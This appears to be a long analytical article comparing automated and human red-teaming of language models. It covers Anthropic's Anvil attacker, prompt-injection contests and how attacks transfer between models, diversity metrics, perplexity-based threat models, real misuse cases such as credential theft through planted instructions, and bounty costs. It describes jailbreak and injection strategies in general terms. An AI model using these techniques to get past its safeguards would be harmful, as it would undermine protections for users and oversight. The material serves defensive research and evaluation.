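Anthropic used Anvil to improve the reasoning classifiers as well as to attack them. To improve them, it assembled 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Starting from known strategies cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours, and the shorter test ranked the versions of the safeguards in the same order as the longer one. However, a classifier with a new kind of weakness could do well on all 79 sessions.

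The researchers then checked the classifiers by replaying a fixed set of attacks, letting Anvil adapt its attacks to each version, and measuring how often attempts to extract reasoning succeeded in real customer traffic. Few tests of adversarial prompts include measurements from real traffic. 智东西 gives these results for earlier and later versions of the safeguards.

| Test | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
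| Static: attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Adaptive: requests before half the sessions leaked, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Adaptive: the same, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Live traffic: successful extraction, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Live traffic: successful extraction, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

Results improved on all three tests, but by very different amounts. The static miss rate fell by a factor of almost 80, while Anvil needed only about three times as many requests to succeed. On Opus 5, 8.1% of real extraction attempts still succeeded, although the static test alone would have made the problem seem nearly solved.

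*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study, also found that static attacks mostly failed. It ran four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests and its own attacker and judges. Adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successful jailbreaks.

Counting requests also lets Anthropic compare safeguards after success rates have become saturated, provided that the same Claude model runs Anvil each time.

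The live figures support the adaptive test only roughly. Only Fable 5.1 appears in both sets of results, and its live rate fell to zero while Anvil could still succeed. Most real users are probably less persistent than Anvil. How much a rate of zero shows also depends on the number of attempts. If there were 100, a true success rate of up to about 3% would be consistent with seeing no successes. A company can also count only the extractions it recognises, so the live rate would be too low if its monitoring missed a new method.

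Anthropic cautions that it made other improvements during the same period, so the fall in successful extraction isn't all due to Anvil. The test and real traffic moved in the same direction, but the results cover too few models and versions for a developer to predict how much the live rate will fall when Anvil's task becomes, say, twice as hard.

### One company on every side

Anthropic built the attacker, the targets and the scoring, and decided which human successes counted. Under the February goal, it would also judge from its own report whether Anvil's findings were more substantial than those from the bounties. Announcing the goal in advance made it harder for Anthropic to choose a flattering comparison afterwards, but "more substantial in aggregate" can still be interpreted in many ways.

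Anthropic has mixed incentives, because it wanted Anvil to succeed but each success is also an admission that someone can get past its safeguards. That makes the basic finding, that Anvil breaks these systems quickly, easier to believe than the exact size of its lead over people. The biology results depend most on Anthropic's opinion, and the hacking results depend least on it, provided that the protected model did all the work itself.

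If Anthropic keeps improving its classifiers against Anvil, they may become good at stopping Anvil in particular, a problem OpenAI also had when it tested GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red. Skye and Eam (2026) argue in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* that evaluations should differ genuinely from the techniques used in training. Their experiment, which Anvil inspired, also shows why improvements need checking on ordinary requests. They had an AI agent retrain a small open model whose tendency to refuse had been removed. On questions kept out of the agent's development work, judgements that the model had given harmful help fell from 470 out of 663 to one. But judgements that it had refused a harmless request rose from none to 25 out of 348, about 7%, which exceeded their limit of five percentage points.

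Outsiders can't easily repeat Anthropic's tests with the same attacker. When Anthropic switched on the safeguards of the Claude model running Anvil, they blocked up to 97% of the attack sessions, 85% of them at the first request. This makes it harder for criminals to build their own Anvil from a public Claude model, but also for independent testers, who would need an exemption from Anthropic or another strong model that will carry out attacks.

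## What people and machines each find and miss

In Anthropic's samples of attacks on its biology safeguards, people used 48 strategies and Anvil used 36. How much a set of test attacks covers also depends on its range of harms, languages, media (text, images or sound) and interaction types, such as a single prompt, a long conversation or an email planted for an agent to read. A program that tries a thousand English rewordings of every request on a list covers the listed harms thoroughly but may cover very little else.

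### Measuring variety

The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of coverage. Suppose 1,000 attacks succeed, 910 of them with one strategy and ten with each of nine others. Two successes picked at random would have an 83% chance of using the same strategy (0.91² + 9 × 0.01²).

Counting distinct clusters of attacks, as Anthropic did, is better, provided that the human and machine samples are the same size and grouped by the same rules. The basis for grouping also matters. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports on 1,433 winning attacks from a contest. Many used the same persuasive tactic on quite different applications, so counting by application would have made the collection look more varied than it was.

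Another measure is the average similarity of the attacks' embeddings. For *n* attacks with embeddings *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ, it is

2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) · Σ cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ), summed over every pair *i* < *j*.

A low average similarity between pairs of attacks means the text is varied, but the attacks may differ in topic rather than strategy, as Song and colleagues found for jailbreaks. A rare discovery also barely changes the average. If 99 of 100 attacks share one strategy and the last uses a new one, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs include the new attack.

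Quality-diversity search looks for prompts that are varied as well as effective. Rainbow Teaming, introduced by Samvelyan and colleagues in 2024, does this with a grid that has types of harm on one axis and styles of attack on the other. The program takes a prompt from the grid, picks a cell and has a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell. A judge model compares the target model's reply with its reply to the prompt already in the cell, and the program keeps the more effective prompt. Each cell holds only one prompt, so a hundred rewordings of one jailbreak can't fill the grid. The share of cells with a working attack measures coverage, but a full grid can still omit a harm that nobody thought to list.

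### Thousands of working attacks, few strategies

Repetition also matters when developers train a model on the attacks they have found. *PIPETTE* tested this with two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which learn to write prompt injections by reinforcement learning. Each attacked two small open models on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers kept every injection that worked. On Qwen3 4B, PISmith broke 385 tasks, with roughly 19 working injections per broken task, and RL-Hammer broke 187, with roughly 23.

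The researchers then trained fresh copies of the models to resist each collection. They used either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy what it did when no injection was present. Finally, they attacked the trained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three methods absent from the training. Each percentage in the table is the highest of the three success rates. The last row is for the researchers' own attacker, which earns an extra reward for strategies it hasn't used before.

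| Source of training attacks | Qwen3 4B: attacks collected | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks collected | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| PIPETTE | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

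PISmith's collection was larger than RL-Hammer's on both models, yet it produced the more easily hijacked model in three of the four comparisons. These differences could be due to chance. Each task is worth 2.5 points, so three of the four gaps amount to only one or two tasks, and the other is 19 tasks against 11. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected model. The rates therefore describe tasks already known to be vulnerable.

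The results support only the conclusion that a bigger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence. They don't show that size is harmful, since PIPETTE's collections were the largest and gave the lowest hijacking rate in every test. Over the four tests of 40 tasks, models trained on PIPETTE's collections were hijacked 15 times, compared with 33 for RL-Hammer's and 43 for PISmith's.

To find out whether the two older attackers were repeating themselves, the researchers reduced each collection to its basic strategies:

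1. A language model read each working injection and recorded the strategies in it. Each record had a name, the passage concerned and an explanation of how it redirected the agent, without details of the particular task.
2. The program turned the explanations into embeddings and looked for a much smaller set of strategies from which it could approximately rebuild them all. It did this by minimising ½‖**X** − **DΓ**‖² + α‖**Γ**‖₁, where **X** holds the explanations, **D** the basic strategies and **Γ** the amount of each strategy in each explanation. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many strategies to explain one injection.
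3. A language model wrote a description of each basic strategy, and the program merged those with nearly identical descriptions.

The result is a dictionary of strategies. A language model rates how fully the dictionary explains each new injection, and the researchers convert the rating to a scale from 0 to 1. A reworded old attack scores close to 1, and an unfamiliar strategy scores close to 0.

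The researchers rebuilt the dictionaries every 25 training steps and checked how well they explained injections from ChatInject, one of the three attacks kept out of training. If an attacker kept finding new strategies, this score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stopped rising or gradually fell early on. PIPETTE's attacker reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama.

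These scores are rough because language models did both the extracting and the rating. PISmith's decline also shows a flaw in the measure, because a collection can't lose strategies when attacks are only added to it. The researchers suspect that repeated attacks dominated the fitting and crowded out rarer ones. For their own attacker, they avoided this by adding a record to the dictionary only if the existing entries explained it poorly.

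That filter kept duplicates out of the dictionary, but the training data included every working injection. The collections therefore differed in size and in how much repetition they contained, as well as in their strategies. A cleaner test would be to remove the duplicates from PISmith's collection, then train one model on what remained and another on the same number of injections drawn at random from the full set.

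### Estimating what nobody found

A list of the strategies that people and programs have found does not show how many both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Applying this method, called capture-recapture, to Anthropic's counts gives an illustrative estimate, which is not one of Anthropic's own results.

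According to 智东西, 30 strategies appeared in both samples. Anvil therefore found 30 of the people's 48, or 62.5%. If it also found 62.5% of all the strategies that exist, its 36 imply a total of

48 × 36 / 30 = 57.6,

or about 58. The two sides together used 54, so about four would remain undiscovered.

This estimate of the total number of strategies is probably too low. The method assumes that the strategies people find are no easier for machines to find than the rest, but some strategies are easier for both. Suppose there are really 100 strategies, 40 easy and 60 hard, and each side has an 80% chance of finding any easy one and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each side finds 38, including about 26 that both find. The formula then gives about 55, little more than half the true number.

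Any starting strategies that researchers gave Anvil may also have increased the overlap. If Anvil would have missed ten of the 30 shared strategies without that help, its total would be 26 and the overlap 20. The estimate would then rise to 62, and the number undiscovered from about four to about eight.

Mistakes in sorting strategies can push the estimate the other way, because splitting one shared strategy in two makes the overlap too small. The estimate of about four is still better read as a rough minimum than a best guess, and it covers only strategies against one company's biology safeguards.

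### Harms outside the list

Programs are much better than people at working through a long list of harms. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* ran its automated attacks on 7,826 requests in ten categories. The professionals in the 2024 study took about 15 minutes for a successful attack. At that pace, one person would need almost 2,000 hours to go through the list once.

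People are thought to be better than automated search at noticing harms that nobody has listed in advance. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* describes how red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech feature found cases where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. A program designed to detect forbidden content would probably not have counted this as a failure. OpenAI says outside testers are most useful when a model has a new ability and nobody knows yet what a good benchmark for it would measure.

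This is a company's account of its successes. It includes no automated tester for comparison and no record of what the people missed. People who choose their own topics can also leave large gaps. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for instance, never asked for malicious code.

Researchers have also started to use automated searches to find surprising kinds of failure. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for categories of ordinary user query that lead a model to break its character specification, a document setting out how it should behave. The categories are meant to be broad enough to turn up in real use. Such a program could find circumstances that the developer never considered, but somebody still has to write the specification. If the specification doesn't cover imitating voices, for example, the search has no basis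 for reporting it.

### Expert knowledge, languages and media

Companies often cite expert knowledge as a reason for using people. Experts can both attack the model and judge its replies, and the evidence for their value is better for judging. The red-teamers who recovered unlearned biology answers in 2024 had no training in biosecurity, so skill at attacking can matter a good deal even without knowledge of the field. Someone still has to be able to tell whether a biology answer is correct and dangerous. OpenAI used scientists for this kind of work on its o1 models, including assessing how well the models could develop protocols for biological experiments.

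Experts may also find more when they have longer to learn a system. Anthropic says its sustained work with government testers, including daily contact at critical stages, uncovered more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation would have. Those testers also had unusually good access, so it is impossible to tell from their results how much expertise alone contributed.

An attacker may translate a harmful request to try to get it past a safeguard, and programs already do this well. According to 智东西, repeatedly rewording or translating a request was one of Anvil's two main approaches in the hacking tests. A separate problem is that a model's reply can harm speakers of a particular language, for example by using a local slur or making a false claim about a regional election. An English-speaking tester who reads the reply in translation could miss the problem.

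Microsoft relies on people for this second problem. In April 2025 the head of its AI red team said in SC Media that the team had members who were fluent in 17 languages, including Mongolian and Telugu, and knew the cultures concerned. In July 2026 Microsoft announced a programme to bring in more outside testers, partly because patterns of abuse can differ a lot between regions and languages.

That is reasonable, but it only shows what Microsoft believes and how it staffs its tests, not how many failures native speakers find that a program would miss. The SC Media article goes further, arguing that only humans can determine whether a reply is biased or makes them uncomfortable. A person is certainly the authority on their own discomfort. Bias is less clear, because people disagree about it, and current models read many languages and could flag some cases. An evaluator could test this by having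 native speakers and a judge model label the same replies separately, then asking other native speakers to settle the disagreements.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's testing, points out that images and sound give attackers additional ways to exploit a model. The best examples of these attacks come from people. OpenAI's red-teamers got past DALL-E's defences against sexually explicit images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of permitted things that look like forbidden ones. Such examples don't show that people have a lasting advantage, since developers could train an attacker model on images too.

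### Conversations and agents

Holding a conversation no longer gives people the advantage it seemed to give them in 2024, because automated attackers now use several turns too.

Programs that attack agents can also work out where to put an attack. *MUZZLE* (2026) tested agents that use web applications and found 44 distinct indirect prompt injections. Three crossed between applications, and another attack was a phishing scenario designed for an agent. The researchers say earlier work hadn't found these classes of attack. They ran no human contest on the same applications, so we don't know whether people would have found them too.

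### Is creativity the difference?

The usual explanation for what people add is that they are creative, while programs repeat old ideas. Some evidence supports this. In Anthropic's samples, 18 strategies appeared only among the people's attacks and six only among Anvil's. RL-Hammer and PISmith kept reusing a few tricks, and the AI agents that wrote new gradient searches mostly recombined published ideas.

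But people repeat themselves too, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did when reusing templates raised their hourly pay. RL-Hammer and PISmith had a similar incentive, since they were rewarded mainly for successful attacks. When PIPETTE rewarded its attacker for new strategies, the attacker found more of them. This suggests that much of the repetition comes from the incentives.

Programs have also produced attacks that look original by any ordinary standard, including MUZZLE's cross-application injections and the self-replicating ones that GPT-Red found.

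The number and variety of bug bounty participants may explain part of the remaining gap. They have different jobs, languages and habits, while Anvil's sessions all run on closely related models. Anthropic's counts therefore compare many different attackers with something closer to one attacker making many attempts. A typical participant may well have used far fewer strategies than Anvil. Anthropic could check this explanation by counting each participant's strategies separately, and by running Anvil on models from several developers to see whether any of the 18 missing strategies appear.

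## Whether attacks transfer between models and resemble real ones

A test attack is more useful to an evaluator if it works on models other than its first target and resembles something a real attacker might send. Suffixes found by gradient search transfer unpredictably. Attacks in ordinary language have transferred more reliably, whether people or models wrote them, but the published figures are easy to misread.

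### Measuring transfer

To measure transfer, researchers take attacks that succeeded on model A, run them on model B and report the share that succeed again. That share depends on how they chose the attacks. Suppose half the attacks in a pool each succeed 40% of the time on either model and the other half each succeed 2% of the time. A random attack from the pool then succeeds 21% of the time. But about 95% of the attacks that succeed on A will come from the stronger half, so the selected attacks will succeed on B about 38% of the time. The two models are equally robust and each attack works as well on B as on A, but a reader who compared 38% with 21% might conclude that B was weaker, and one who expected 100% might conclude that the attacks transferred badly.

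The best reference point is how often the same attacks succeed on a second run against A, which in this example is also 38%. This assumes that A hasn't changed between runs. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), a study of an early public contest, found that prompts that had beaten ChatGPT did poorly when rerun on it, largely because OpenAI had updated the model.

A model's average transfer rate also depends on whether it includes attacks first found on that same model. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) excludes the models used in its search from its transfer rate. Dziemian and colleagues, who analysed the prompt injection contest that OpenAI later copied, included the original targets. They report that 2.5% of 2,679 successful attacks, or about 67, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But 44 of the 2,679 were first found on Opus, and at least half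 of those worked again, so about a third or more of the 67 successes weren't transfers from another model.

### Transfer in two public contests

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the four-week contest in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models, for $171,800 in prizes. The researchers reran successful attacks on the other models and found that attacks on robust models usually worked on weaker ones too. Models from the same developer also tended to fail on the same attacks.

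They then kept 4,700 attacks, up to five for each pairing of a model with a forbidden behaviour, and ran them on 19 models. The models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all of them with ten. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Neither model was in the contest, so nobody had picked the attacks for beating them, which makes this the study's clearest evidence of transfer.

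Dziemian and colleagues give more detailed figures for the later contest, where they kept up to nine successful attacks per pairing.

| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% (second run) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the weaker models |

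Attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked about as well on many other models as on Opus, but attacks that had succeeded against Qwen, one of the weaker models, almost never worked on the strongest.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that get past strong safety training must exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, and that many models share this weakness. The contest's design could also explain the transfer. Contestants could switch between models and reuse what had worked, so some of the attacks that succeeded against Opus had probably succeeded against easier models first. Their transfer from Opus to those models would then partly result from how contestants found them. Assigning each contestant to one model would separate the two explanations.

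The figures also rest on fewer independent attacks than they seem to. The researchers looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group had 63 attacks, all written by one contestant, and covered 21 scenarios and nine models.

### Whether fluent attacks transfer better

Model-written prompts can transfer about as widely as GCG suffixes. In HarmBench, prompts that TAP had found on GPT-4 did better on average across 19 open models than GCG suffixes from Llama 2 and Vicuna, even though the 19 included models that GCG had used to optimise the suffixes. This is only weak evidence that fluent text transfers better, because the suffixes did better than the TAP prompts on Claude 1, and the human-written templates, which were also fluent, did worse than either on the open models.

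Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether natural wording affects transfer in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They forced an automated token search to use increasingly common pairs of tokens, then sent the resulting prompts to GPT models and strong open models. For most targets, the transfer rate stayed high however strict the requirement was. More natural wording didn't prevent transfer, but it doesn't seem to have caused it either.

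Some of the human attacks in the contest weren't fluent prose. Two of the strategies that transferred best, at around 30%, were faking the syntax that separates parts of a conversation and faking earlier user and assistant messages. Transfer seems to depend more on an attack's strategy than on how naturally it reads or who wrote it. The evidence is indirect, because these comparisons used different targets and attacks of different strengths. A fair test would take human-written and model-written attacks that succeed equally often on one model and run both sets on other models.

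### What transfer tells an evaluator

Because attacks transfer, researchers can screen a new model with a stored set instead of running another contest. In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that wasn't in the contest, which is good evidence of improvement. The models ranked in roughly the same order in the reruns as in the contest. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was clearly the weakest in the contest but did better than some other models in the reruns.

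A low transfer rate is much weaker evidence of robustness. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen worked on Opus, so an evaluator who had only those attacks would have given Opus a perfect score. Yet contestants broke Opus in 35% of the scenarios.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, found the same with jailbreaks. They tested prompts shared online on a version of ChatGPT released in November 2023, and about 71% now succeeded less than 10% of the time. The most effective prompts still worked 48% of the time. Changing 5% of their words raised the success rate to 78%, and changing 10% raised it to 86%. OpenAI was apparently much better at blocking particular wordings than the strategies behind them.

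Transfer rates can also be misleading when the target model rarely refuses. Shen and colleagues report that the best of these prompts succeeded 94% of the time on Dolly, an early open model. But Dolly answered 86% of the same forbidden questions without a jailbreak, so the prompt added only 8 percentage points.

### Four parts of realism

People often call a test attack realistic or unrealistic as a whole, but it can be realistic in some respects and not in others:

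- its form, meaning whether it looks like something an attacker would send
- the access it assumes, including what the attacker knows about the target
- the effort behind it, in time, money and computing
- its goal, meaning what the attacker gets if it works

The injection contest was only partly realistic. Contestants wrote the attacks and planted them in places an outsider could plausibly reach, such as a product review or a code comment, but they knew much more about the agent's task than most real attackers would. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks rather than an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the real world. "Upper bound" is too strong, though, because more skilled attackers with the same information might have succeeded more often.

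An attacker's access to the agent can affect results more than the wording of the prompt does. In the larger contest, attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when contestants hid instructions in material the agent read, and in 5.7% when they typed to the agent directly. A test that puts a realistic prompt where real attackers couldn't put it would therefore give a poor estimate of the risk.

### Jailbreaks from real users, 2022 to 2024

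Early evidence of what real attacks look like came from prompts people had posted online. Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, dated December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. These averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. Many resembled innocent requests for role-play and games, which makes them hard to filter by topic.

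Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 accounts kept refining and sharing them for more than 100 days. The collection probably under-represents careful attackers, because members of some Discord groups asked others not to spread their prompts to public sites, so that developers wouldn't notice them.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) looked instead at logs of chatbot conversations with users who had not been asked to attack the models. Its researchers kept 16,854 single-turn prompts and had GPT-4 label the tactics in each, which gave 5,688 distinct clusters of tactics. The same process found 162 clusters in 400 prompts from PAIR and 149 in 398 from TAP. Those totals aren't comparable, because the human sample was about 40 times as large. The difference per prompt was much smaller, with users combining 6.3 tactics on average, compared with 4.6 for PAIR and 4.7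 for TAP.

The filtering will have widened even that gap. The researchers kept a conversation only if OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged it and the prompt then drew a harmful reply from a lightly safety-trained model. They therefore left out the clumsy, unsuccessful attempts that real users also make.

In one study, language models wrote new attacks using tactics collected from people's prompts. Against Vicuna 7B, the successful attacks had an average perplexity of about 9, as did PAIR's, while GCG's averaged over 4,000. A program can therefore write realistic attacks, if realism means only that a prompt reads naturally and uses tactics that people use.

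### What developers saw in 2026

Threat reports, in which developers describe misuse they have detected, provide more information about attackers' access, effort and goals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In many of them, a cleverly worded prompt wasn't the main way past the safeguards.

Some attackers spread a harmful task over several requests. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons hid what its software was for and divided the work among sessions, so that no single session revealed the purpose. Anthropic blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. In another case, a buyer for Russian defence customers asked for quotes, supplier lists and tender documents, and each request looked like ordinary office work. A benchmark that sends one openly harmful request at a time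 doesn't test for either pattern.

Other attackers switched models. One platform resold Claude access to virologists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, and its developers built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic and its partners took the network down in May, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic ruled out switching models in its cyber tests when it disallowed nine of the outside experts' successes.

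Stolen access was also common. One activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model. An evaluation may therefore overstate how much account bans help if it assumes that an attacker has only one account, which the company can close after a hundred failures.

The report also describes a real prompt injection campaign. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations, and the system gave up the credentials it held. The attacker then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days, with small changes for each. Evaluators also save effort by reusing attacks that have worked elsewhere.

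Anthropic warns that the cases in its report are its most notable ones, not typical ones, and it can describe only the misuse it noticed. The report can show that a method is in use, but not how common it is. A sample of live traffic, like the one Anthropic used to check its reasoning classifiers, is better evidence of frequency.

People still trade jailbreak prompts. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes Telegram offers of jailbreaks for Claude models, and a forum user who claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's system prompt a day after its release. ZeroFox sells security services, and the advertisements don't prove that the prompts work.

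### Are human-written attacks more realistic?

The usual argument for human red-teaming is much weaker now than it was in 2023. It holds that attacks by people resemble real ones because real attackers are people, which was fairly convincing when most known jailbreaks were prompts that someone had written and posted. Anthropic reports that AI carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations it describes, while people chose the targets and reviewed what was stolen. An earlier Anthropic analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse by March 2026 found that the most dangerous users stood out for how they orchestrated the work, and no longer for their technical skill.

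One espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, then modify and rebuild the malware until they no longer did. Automated red-teaming uses the same cycle of proposing, scoring and revising, but targets a language model instead of security software. The report that describes the group doesn't mention anyone running a large automated search for jailbreaks, but attackers who can build the malware system could probably build one for jailbreaks too. Evaluators therefore can't assume that only laboratories would try model-generated attacks.

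Human testers may still pursue more realistic goals. A person who knows how procurement fraud works might think of spreading it over fifty routine requests, while nothing in a list of harmful questions would lead an attacker model to do this. But this depends on what the tester knows and what the test allows. If a contestant is paid for getting a model to take one forbidden action in one turn, the resulting attack is no more like the Yemen case than one generated by a program.

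### Assuming the strongest attacker

Many people in computer security would object that realism is the wrong standard. Cryptographers assume an opponent knows everything about a system except its secret key, because designs leak and attackers improve. By the same reasoning, an evaluator should give test attackers every advantage and fix whatever they find, even if today's criminals would not have found it.

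Transfer strengthens this argument, because one skilled attacker can supply many less skilled ones. Shen and colleagues found five jailbreaks that each succeeded over 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The earliest had been online for more than 240 days, where anyone could copy it. The average user's skill is a poor guide to risk when the best attacks are so easy to obtain.

Almost every system fails against a strong enough attacker, so developers have to decide which failures to fix first. Considering how realistic each attack is helps them decide. For example, a failure that needs the model's weights matters less for a closed model, unless someone steals the weights or the attack transfers from another model. But lack of realism is a bad reason to leave a strong attack out of the test, particularly when the only objection is that the prompt looks odd.

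### Comparing attacks at equal plausibility

Boreiko and colleagues tried to settle how much looking odd should count. Their threat model, a statement of what an attacker is allowed to do, requires every attack to pass the same test of plausibility. They counted how often each token follows each other token in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. From those counts they estimated *P*(*b* | *a*), the probability that token *b* comes after token *a*, with a small correction for pairs that never occurred. The perplexity of eight consecutive tokens is then

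PPL = (∏ 1/*P*(*w*ᵢ | *w*ᵢ₋₁))^(1/7), multiplying over *i* = 2, …, 8.

An attack is allowed only if its perplexity stays below 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. This is very lenient, since guessing uniformly at random among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000, so the rule excludes only the strangest strings. Because the score comes from a table of counts rather than a language model, it is the same for every target model, and anyone can look up which pair of tokens made a prompt fail.

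The researchers then adapted five attacks to consider only candidates that passed. The table shows average success rates on 300 HarmBench requests against ten open models. PRS randomly searches for suffix tokens inside a fixed prompt template, and AutoDAN is the genetic algorithm.

| Attack | No restriction | Adapted to pass |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
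| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The filter stopped nearly all the PRS and GCG attacks that had not been adapted to it. The adapted versions lost only a few points and still beat the methods designed to produce natural text. Jain and colleagues had concluded in 2023 that a gradient search could not both pass a perplexity filter and break the model reliably, but these later results suggest that their adapted attack was too weak. Against Llama 2 7B, adapted PRS had a 62% success rate whether the filter used the table of counts or the model's own perplexity, though beating the filter based on the model's perplexity took about four and a half times as much computing.

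A stricter threshold offers real protection but also blocks some ordinary text. When the researchers set it so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, PRS had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B.

The results don't show that token search beats model-written attacks in general. PAIR used Mixtral as its attacker, a far weaker model than those behind GPT-Red or Anvil, and PRS's template gave it an advantage. The comparison also included no human attackers.

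The measure covers only the form of an attack, and only partly, since a string of common pairs can still be nonsense as a whole. Boreiko and colleagues also report how much computation each attack needed, which is one kind of effort, but they assume white-box access and take their goals from a benchmark. Plausibility also depends on the text collection, which was officially English only. When the researchers translated the HarmBench requests, the filter rejected 69% of them in Finnish and 29% in German, compared with 0.3% in English.

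## What human and automated testing cost

Cost is the hardest of the four criteria to compare between human and automated testing. Nasr and colleagues note that an automated attack often makes orders of magnitude more attempts than a person, yet may still finish sooner or find more flaws.

A company has to pay for testers' hours, prizes, queries and computing, and it also has to recruit the human testers and build or train the automated attacker. With either method, someone then has to judge the model's replies, remove duplicates and have an expert check what is left. Published prices rarely include all of this.

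### Cost per distinct, confirmed finding

Researchers usually report the cost per success. *TRACE* (2026) defines it as the average budget per request divided by the attack success rate (ASR), so an attack that costs $0.50 per request and succeeds on a quarter of them costs $2 per success. The number of requests cancels out, so a test with 50 requests and one with 5,000 should give about the same figure.

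A developer gains little from finding the same flaw twice, though, so a more useful measure is

cost per distinct, confirmed finding = total cost / number of different findings that survive checking.

The cost per distinct strategy found depends on the size of the test. In the earlier example, one strategy accounts for 91% of successes and nine others for 1% each. If each success costs $1, a hundred successes will include between six and seven of the ten strategies on average, at about $15 per strategy. A thousand will almost certainly include all ten, at $100 per strategy.

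False successes also raise the cost. If a share *v* of reported successes are real, a real success costs 1/*v* times as much as a reported one. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) tested two scoring rubrics on 1,100 replies that people had already labelled. On average, 66.5% of the reported successes were real with the StrongREJECT rubric and 91.3% with a stricter one. With the StrongREJECT rubric, the judges often counted replies that merely discussed a harmful topic. The stricter rubric would cut the cost of a real success from 1.5 times the reported cost to 1.1 times.

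### Anthropic's human programmes

For the first test of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) looking for a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms.

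The programme paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour on the central estimate, and produced 113 reports. None of the jailbreaks was universal, but nine got answers to more than six of the ten questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. That comes to roughly $10,600 and 520 hours for each of the nine. A confirmed finding would have cost more, because the most severe reports mostly relied on flaws in the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to match the marking scheme.

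In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and one entry was clearly a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes, or about $15 per hour of testing, all of it to the four participants who got answers to all eight questions. Prizes keep costs low because most participants are unpaid. At an assumed professional rate of $100 an hour, the same testing would have cost $370,000.

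For the 2026 successor, Anthropic ran bounties on four systems, with top payments of $25,000 to $35,000. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Attempts per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | about 53,000 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
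| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | about 114,000 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

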